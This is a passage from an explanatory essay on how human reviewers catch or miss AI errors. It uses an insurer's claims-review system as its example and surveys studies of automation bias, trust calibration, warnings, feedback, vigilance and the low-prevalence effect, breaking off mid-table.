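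Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score is higher when there is confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and wrong answers get more weight as mistakes become more harmful. GPT-4 scored best of the eight for a user who needs to be only 50% confident before using a model, but worst, at 0.379, for one who needs to be 99% confident. The much smaller Alpaca scored best for that second user, at 0.392.

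The reversal in their data is real but small. When mistakes count that heavily, the score is roughly people's average doubt about a model's wrong answers. It implies that people gave both models' wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, with GPT-4 perhaps two points higher. These beliefs were also the small language model's predictions, since participants did not know which model they were judging. All eight models are now outdated, but the calculus example does not depend on them. It applies to any system whose successes lead people to trust it where it fails.

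### Do AI mistakes cluster?

In their 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that people can manage human errors because those errors follow familiar patterns. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and they often show that they are unsure. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes seem random, and that AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

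AI errors cluster, but often in places that a reviewer would not guess. If they were random, an assessor could not learn where to look for them. ChatGPT 3.5's failures in maths fit the argument for randomness in one respect, since they were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. But such errors can still cluster around something else. Tsiokos's networks erred mostly near the cutoffs, and the models that Kelly and colleagues tested erred mostly by misreading pictures.

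The clusters can also be patchy, since the stronger of those models usually failed on only one of several near-identical tasks. The claim about confidence is better supported. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models gave plausible wrong answers where older models had declined to answer.

### Error boundaries that people can learn

An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues ran experiments on which error boundaries people can learn by working with a system. People did better when the boundary took few features to describe and when the AI failed consistently. For example, "wrong whenever there is a second insurer" is easier to learn than "wrong on about a third of scanned invoices from before 2020 with more than six lines".

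This is a reason to consider more than accuracy when choosing a system, and it makes updates risky. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the human-AI team less accurate, because the new version makes errors where the user has learned to trust it.

In the claims system, for example, suppose the assessor has learned to check the 100 double-cover claims. She catches all 30 errors there but misses the 20 scattered among the other claims. The vendor then releases a version that fixes 25 of the double-cover errors but adds 15 new errors elsewhere, for a total of 40 instead of 50. The assessor still checks the double-cover claims, so she catches 5 errors and misses 35. The system's accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but the number of wrong decisions that get past her has risen by three quarters, from 20 to 35.

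Bansal, Nushi and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 935 out of 950, or 98.4%. Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors, though this sometimes makes it less accurate. An insurer that buys its system usually can't do that, but it can run both versions on the same claims before switching and tell its assessors where the new errors are.

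### Ask reviewers before teaching them

The insurer should find out what its assessors expect before it tries to correct them, and it can use the same method as these experiments. Before anyone sees the error profile, each assessor reads a few dozen claims without the drafts and estimates the chance that the system got each one right. The insurer then averages the estimates for each kind of claim and compares them with the measured accuracy.

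If assessors expect the AI to be right on 97% of double-cover claims and the true figure is 70%, they will probably miss errors there. If they expect 80% on complicated hospital bills and the true figure is 99%, they will waste time checking those bills and may change correct drafts. They need no training on the kinds of claim where their estimates are already about right.

The insurer can also show an assessor one draft, tell her whether it was right, and ask whether this changes her estimate for another claim. Her answer would show how much one striking success or failure affects her trust in the AI's other drafts. Vafa and colleagues measured only the general pattern across people and note that individuals may differ, so the insurer should ask its own assessors.

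### Telling people where the AI fails

The most direct remedy is to tell reviewers where the system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on how people deal with wrong AI answers, highlights one by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which people read short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. The review describes this approach as promising but supported by little evidence so far. None of the reviewed studies compared high-risk and low-risk kinds of content, so it is unclear whether people check an answer more carefully merely because they know its subject is error-prone.

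*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) automates the search for what to teach. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group as a rule in plain words, and people practise with the rules before they start work. This training made people more accurate at deciding whether a road photograph contained a traffic light, but it was less effective when they answered written questions with a chatbot's help.

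For the claims system, such a rule might be "If the patient has a second insurer, work out which policy pays first before you read the draft." This gives an assessor a specific step to take as soon as she opens the file. It is much narrower than general AI literacy training, which the next section covers through a trial with physicians. But rules like this cover only weak spots that someone has already found, and they go out of date when the system changes.

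### Warnings about error

Warnings are easier to give, because nobody has to know where the system fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them on an invented medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 samples, they saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was wrong on 10 samples, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more without the AI.

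In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The groups corrected 87%, 80% and 71% of the wrong recommendations. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The experiment supports telling people about errors, but it does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Neither message made people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right.

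The group that had read nothing about accuracy later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true rate of 17%, but knowing roughly how often the AI erred did not protect these participants, who had followed more of its wrong advice than either of the other groups.

In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. Warned participants misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. When both groups then classified samples of the same kind without the AI, their error rates were 14% and 28%. But when Vicente and Matute added a group that worked without AI from the start, people with AI help made more errors than that group, even after a warning.

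Other studies are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

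The difference is probably how easy the answer is to check. Vicente and Matute's participants knew the rule and had the evidence in front of them, so someone who looked again could see that the AI was wrong. A medical student who doubts a diagnosis may have no quick way to check it. A warning is most likely to help an assessor when the answer is plain in the file, such as the total on an invoice. It will help less with a double-cover claim if she has to find and read a second insurer's policy.

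### Feedback

Reviewers might correct their expectations if they noticed the AI's mistakes as they worked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth it always disagreed with participants, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their answers.

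In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and the advisor's record affected how many adopted its final answer. When the advisor had always been right, 95% did, compared with 61% when it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not. This time, the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint. The results below are for those who had full conversations.

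| | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Without feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Participants without feedback could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In the first four conversations, when the advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. They often resisted a false answer and then relied on the same advisor just as much the next time. In the second experiment, they even rated the advisor that had always been wrong as making more mistakes, yet they relied on it no less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

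The advisor argued for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, so its errors were not the ones a language model would make by itself. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations. The researchers also arranged for the advisor to agree with each participant half the time and for half of her own answers to be wrong, so she could not judge its quality by whether it agreed with her. An experienced assessor is right far more often and could learn something from her disagreements with the system. Even so, noticing an error and relying less on its source are evidently separate steps, and people may need someone else to confirm the error before they take the second.

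Reliance was also high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, participants sided with the advisor in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. This rose only to 90% when the advisor had a perfect record, and fell to 55% when it had been right half the time. An insurer should therefore not expect new assessors to start out cautious and rely on the system more as it proves accurate.

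Assessors seldom get the kind of feedback these participants had. A patient who is overpaid may never complain, and an appeal can take months. The insurer can supply feedback by having a specialist recheck some of the claims each assessor has accepted and telling her the results within days. It should choose those claims by kind. If the specialist rechecks ten random drafts from a system that is right 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none contains an error, and the assessor will learn only that the system is good. Among ten double-cover drafts, that chance is about 3%. Giving her separate results for each kind of claim also makes it harder for her to blend them into a single opinion of the system's ability, which is how the false belief survived in Dreyfuss and Raux's model.

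## Why experts accept wrong advice

Knowing where the claims system errs helps an assessor choose which drafts to check, but she can still approve a wrong draft when the file in front of her shows the error. Suppose a draft has the patient's first insurer pay in full, but a policy two pages later shows that the second insurer should have paid first. The assessor has the evidence and the training to see this. If she approves the draft anyway, she makes a commission error.

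Experiments have produced commission errors in students, nurses, physicians, radiologists and teachers, but researchers disagree about the cause. The assessor may be saving herself the work of reading the policy. She may defer to the computer as an authority. She may anchor on the draft's answer and adjust too little from it. Or the draft may simply mislead her, as a wrong note from a colleague would. The remedy depends on the cause. A bonus for accuracy could persuade an assessor to read a policy she would otherwise skip, but it would do less for one who has read the policy and whose understanding of it was influenced by the draft.

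### The flight-simulation experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. In an experiment with this design, described in Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to stay on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

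The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these on average, while students without it missed 3%. The next section explains why people make such omission errors. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed about four of these six instructions on average, though nearly a quarter of students followed all six and only one student followed none. The students without the aid received no instructions, so the experiment has no comparison group for these commission errors.

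Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for the others, because it helped on the 88 events where it worked properly. An insurer that compared only such totals would see an improvement but miss the new errors.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce commission errors. Adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify every one. Commission errors fell only in a group whose training described both kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

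Medical software leads clinicians to make similar errors. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies of clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

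### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects against wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

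| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misgraded over half the images. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the trade magazine Inside Precision Medicine.

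Putting these rates into the inequality shows when review would remove more errors than it adds. The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and misgraded 17.7% of the images with right ones, so they would improve on an AI system only if it erred on more than about 28% of mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists would improve on it only if it erred on more than half. The supposed AI in the experiment was wrong on 30%, so even the most experienced radiologists were only slightly more accurate than its suggestions.

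Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed when a suggestion made an image look more suspicious than it was. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* that they were less confident in their own grades, and someone who doubts her own judgment has more reason to rely on another's. But the results compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. They do not show how often the same radiologists would have misgraded the 12 images with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy the suggestions caused.

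### Planted errors and the dispute over automation bias

A dispute about physicians also concerns a missing comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

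Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. The first group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If these physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the three cases with planted errors.

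The trial's title attributes the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the drop shows the effect of wrong information instead. A physician might do just as badly after reading a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, which involves no automation.

The trial cannot settle the question, because the comparison group received correct AI recommendations. The difference between the groups therefore combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice, and either could also occur with advice from a person. A control group that received the same wrong recommendations under a human colleague's name would settle it. If physicians followed the wrong advice more often when they believed it came from an AI, the difference would be due to its source. If they followed it equally often, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. Another group with no recommendations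 would show how much harm the wrong advice did, whether attributed to an AI or a colleague.

Even a difference between the two labels would not show automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's original sense, in which people rely on the automated cue instead of searching for themselves. To test for that, researchers would also have to record what physicians looked up before deciding, because a physician can read every source and still be persuaded by a wrong argument.

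*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence on AI in clinical reasoning, including the mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Unlike the trial in Pakistan, an experiment with teachers included a condition in which the advice was labelled as coming from a human. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed whether each was right or wrong. In the harsh version, four answers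 were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.38 points when teachers were told the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 when they were told it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

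The AI label therefore seems to have had its own effect, but a smaller one than the wrong mark. The mark of 5 was three points too low, and teachers who believed a colleague had given it still ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, leaving nearly half of the error in place. This fits anchoring, or the pull of misleading information from any source. The experiment cannot show how much of the 1.38 points the wrong mark caused, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a mark first, and some teachers may not have considered 8 fair.

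Saving effort is a poor explanation here, because a teacher only had to count the right answers in a list of five to find the fair mark. An assessor would be in the same position if a claim had the correct order of payment printed beside the draft. Even then, some assessors would probably leave part of a wrong draft in place.

Authority is a more likely explanation for the extra 0.30 points, but the teachers' ratings do not support Goulas and colleagues' argument that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they considered the AI able and responsible. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one. If they deferred according to perceived ability, they should have deferred less to the AI than to the colleague. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying a decision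 they had already made. Teachers may associate strictness with machines and so find a harsh AI mark plausible, but the experiment did not test this.

The insurer has reason to count harsh and lenient errors separately. Wrongly refusing a claim is like marking too harshly, and paying too much is like marking too leniently. If assessors behaved as the teachers did, they would be slower to correct wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt patients most, when the draft came from an AI rather than a colleague.

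### When saved effort explains the error

In the flight task, by contrast, checking competed with other work, because students had to look away from the moving target to read a gauge. Skitka tested whether the students had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and believed the aid instead. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined they were pilots who heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The scenario also stated how reliable each source was, which varied across 18 versions.

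The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they did not significantly favour the computer. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from not checking the gauges rather than from trusting the aid over them. But a written scenario puts both readings in front of people and gives them time to compare the two. Someone under time pressure can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

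In the first simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for monitoring made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. They may have stopped checking, or they may have considered the decision the computer's to make. Either way, the result fits a division of labour in which the person stops doing her share of the checking.

Paying people for accuracy has a modest effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one. In one of their experiments, with a reminder of the payment on every question, participants asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Participants could evidently do better, as the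 effort explanation predicts. But the AI was almost always wrong, and people without access to it got 27% right under the same payments. Larger rewards might close more of this gap, but these experiments didn't test them.

### AI advice and "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues were mainly interested in whether AI advice stops people from admitting that they do not know. Reviewers can often admit uncertainty. For example, an assessor who is unsure about a double-cover claim can refer it to a specialist, which is much better than making a confident mistake.

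In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that an older, weaker language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be a good strategy. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined only 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect persisted even when AI answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake, with participants declining 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who saw no AI answers.

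Across the conditions without payments, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must have given up right answers, or never tried to find them, because a wrong answer was available. People were also more confident with the AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it in the one experiment that measured confidence.

Payments made people with AI somewhat more willing to say "I don't know". In the experiment with reminders, payments raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. That was still far below the share without AI, which rose from 32% to 41% with payments.

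The participants were not experts, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so Zwaan and colleagues' objection also applies here. The experiments measure the effect of having an answer available, not the effect of the answer coming from an AI. The warning for an insurer is the same either way. If assessors refer fewer claims to specialists after the insurer introduces the system, the drafts may have made the difficult claims easier, or they may have made assessors less aware of what they do not know. The insurer can find out by having specialists check a sample of the claims that assessors no longer refer.

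### Physicians who could have learned from their patients

A reviewer who follows wrong advice can also end up with evidence that seems to confirm it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

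The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

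Their own treatment decisions had distorted the results they saw. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because a larger share of the first group received the drug. A physician who compared the two groups' overall recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately. But the "highly sensitive" group would have included only about three untreated patients.

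In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. They had seen many treated patients recover, about 16 in the first group and 8 in the second, and gave too little weight to the untreated patients, who recovered just as often.

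The authority of AI is probably not the main cause. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly affected whom they treated. A label from any apparently competent source might have had the same effect, though no group in these experiments received one from a person.

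Following the label was also partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot fully separate this reasonable deference from bias. But the physicians also rated the drug wrongly, and those ratings were judgments about the evidence.

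An insurer could create the same trap. Suppose its system marks some claims as "low risk", and assessors check only the others for mistakes. Any mistakes they find will be in those other claims, so the "low risk" labels will appear to be accurate. The insurer can avoid this by sending a random sample of the "low risk" claims for the same checks.

### How far expertise protects

In these experiments, knowledge of the subject helped when it gave the expert an independent view of the case. The experienced radiologists could see something in the image that contradicted the suggestion, though often not clearly enough to reject it. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had no such knowledge and behaved much like the internet users before them.

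Knowledge of AI offers less protection. The physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice was wrong, despite twenty hours of AI literacy training, though the trial had no untrained group and can't show whether training reduced the harm. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their own technological literacy highly, but no clear effect on the rest. It also had a clear effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees, but no clear effect on those without. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues warn that differences between such subgroups are uncertain, but their results give no sign that people who are comfortable with technology are better reviewers.

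Experts may also doubt wrong advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones, and they rejected 16% of the right ones. They made these errors even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been correct.

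The study was a small pilot, and most participants were nurses, who may seldom make such diagnoses alone. It still has a practical use for the insurer. If assessors distrust wrong drafts more than right ones but approve them anyway, their doubts are useful information that the insurer isn't using. It could ask assessors to mark drafts they are unsure of and send those to a second assessor.

### Experts who rely too little

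Other evidence suggests that people can also be too reluctant to take advice from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on advice from an AI system. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it must have missed or rejected much of what it could offer.

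These findings are compatible with the commission errors because the situations differ. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the algorithm make mistakes and then chose whether to use it. An assessor who approves a wrong draft usually does not know it is wrong, and she receives the draft whether or not she wants it. The same person could refuse to use the system after one absurd draft and approve a plausible but wrong draft on another day.

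*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI among experts in a quiz tournament. The 23 players, who averaged three years of competitive experience, formed nine teams and chose AI agents as teammates. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

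The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers, after collaborating with the two AI agents, were right 82% of the time. Someone who always knew which agent to believe would have reached only 78%. When a team was wrong at first, it failed to adopt a right answer from an agent 3.9% of the time. When it was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. By these measures, underreliance was more common than overreliance, and both were rare.

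The measure of overreliance counts only right answers that a team gave up. In about half of all cases, teams had no first answer or were not confident in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. About a quarter of those adopted answers were wrong, which is roughly 13% of all the teams' answers. If these also count as overreliance, the rate was much higher than 1.7%. Most of these cases probably did the teams little harm, because they had no better answer. An assessor who can read the policy has a better option, so the same habit would do the insurer more harm.

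The tournament also had features that many reviews lack. Players were working in their own field, cared about winning, and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's (a later section examines this arrangement). They could also compare two agents, and agreement between the agents was the most common reason for changing an answer. It was usually a good reason, but when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time. An agent's agreement also made teams' own errors harder to correct. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a right answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

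Teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using AI. One of the strongest tended to reject good advice, one of the weakest tended to accept bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. Results from nine teams are weak evidence, but they give the insurer a reason to measure each assessor's catch rate and false override rate before deciding who should review the system's drafts. An excellent assessor may add errors by changing sound drafts, and a less experienced one may miss most of the system's errors.

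## Why rare errors are missed

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice was often wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the test mammograms, and more than half of the recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' study were wrong. An insurer would want a system that errs far less often, in perhaps 2% of drafts. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the catch rates in those experiments may be higher than people would achieve with a good system.

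### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the difficulty of overseeing automation in process plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on in case something went wrong. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't follow its decisions step by step. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgment that the company had considered inadequate.

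The claims assessor is better off than this operator because she can compare a draft with the policy. She would be in the operator's position if the system scored claims for fraud by comparing each one with a million others.

People also struggle to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge cited studies of this ability, called vigilance, that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. She concluded that after about thirty minutes, even someone who is trying hard stops watching a display properly if hardly anything on it changes. Plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an assessor can tick a box to confirm that she has read the policy without taking in what it says.

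### Complacency in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people monitor automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

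After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability caught about 82%. When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures efficiently under either pattern. They could evidently see the failures, but stopped looking for them when two other jobs needed their attention.

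Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made failure rarer still, using a routine that failed once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants who had other tasks noticed, and fewer noticed when the failure came late in the session than when it came early. Many real systems fail less often than once in half an hour.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as effects of attention. Complacency occurs when tasks compete and people move attention from the automated task to the ones they must do by hand. A long run without failures encourages them to move more of it. Automation bias occurs when someone attends to the automated cue and neglects the other evidence, or looks at that evidence without taking it in. Both affect experts too. Parasuraman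 and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, although one kind of training did reduce commission errors in Skitka's experiment.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who divides her time sensibly between three instruments will seldom look at the one that hardly ever fails, so she will sometimes miss its failure. To call her complacent, researchers would have to show that she looked less often than she should have. The same applies to the assessor, who still missed 17% of errors at Lijo's best checking time because finding the rest would have taken more time than it saved.

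### The low-prevalence effect

Research on visual search provides the clearest measurements of how rarity affects detection. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in artificial baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

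Rarity also seems to affect experts at work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since readers in a test session know that no patient is waiting for the result.

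A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets in general. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study behind that report, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency. An assessor might therefore be reasonably good at catching double-cover errors, which she sees every week, but bad at catching an error that the system makes once in 5,000 claims.

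### Why a sensible reviewer misses most rare errors

Signal detection theory applies to comparing a draft with a policy as well as to searching a picture, though the tasks differ. Suppose the assessor could rate her suspicion of each draft on a scale. Right drafts average 0 and wrong drafts average *d′*. The scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some right drafts look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

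The gap *d′* is her *sensitivity*, or how well she can tell wrong drafts from right ones. (In medicine, the word means the catch rate instead.) She treats a draft as wrong if its score is above a threshold. The distance between this threshold and the midpoint of the two averages is her *criterion*.

A score of *x* is exp(*d′x − d′²/2*) times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one. Before she reads the draft, the odds that it is wrong are *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the system's error rate. Multiplying the two gives the odds after she has read it. To make as few mistakes as possible in total, she should flag the draft when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms, she should flag it when

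*x > d′/2 + ln[(1 − e)/e]/d′*

The first term is the midpoint and the second is the criterion. When half the drafts are wrong, the criterion is zero. As errors get rarer, the criterion rises and she needs stronger suspicion before she acts. If missing an error does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the criterion falls to ln[(1 − *e*)/(*k·e*)]/*d′*.

For an assessor with a sensitivity of 2, the formula gives these results:

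| Drafts that are wrong | Harm of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Errors caught | Right drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
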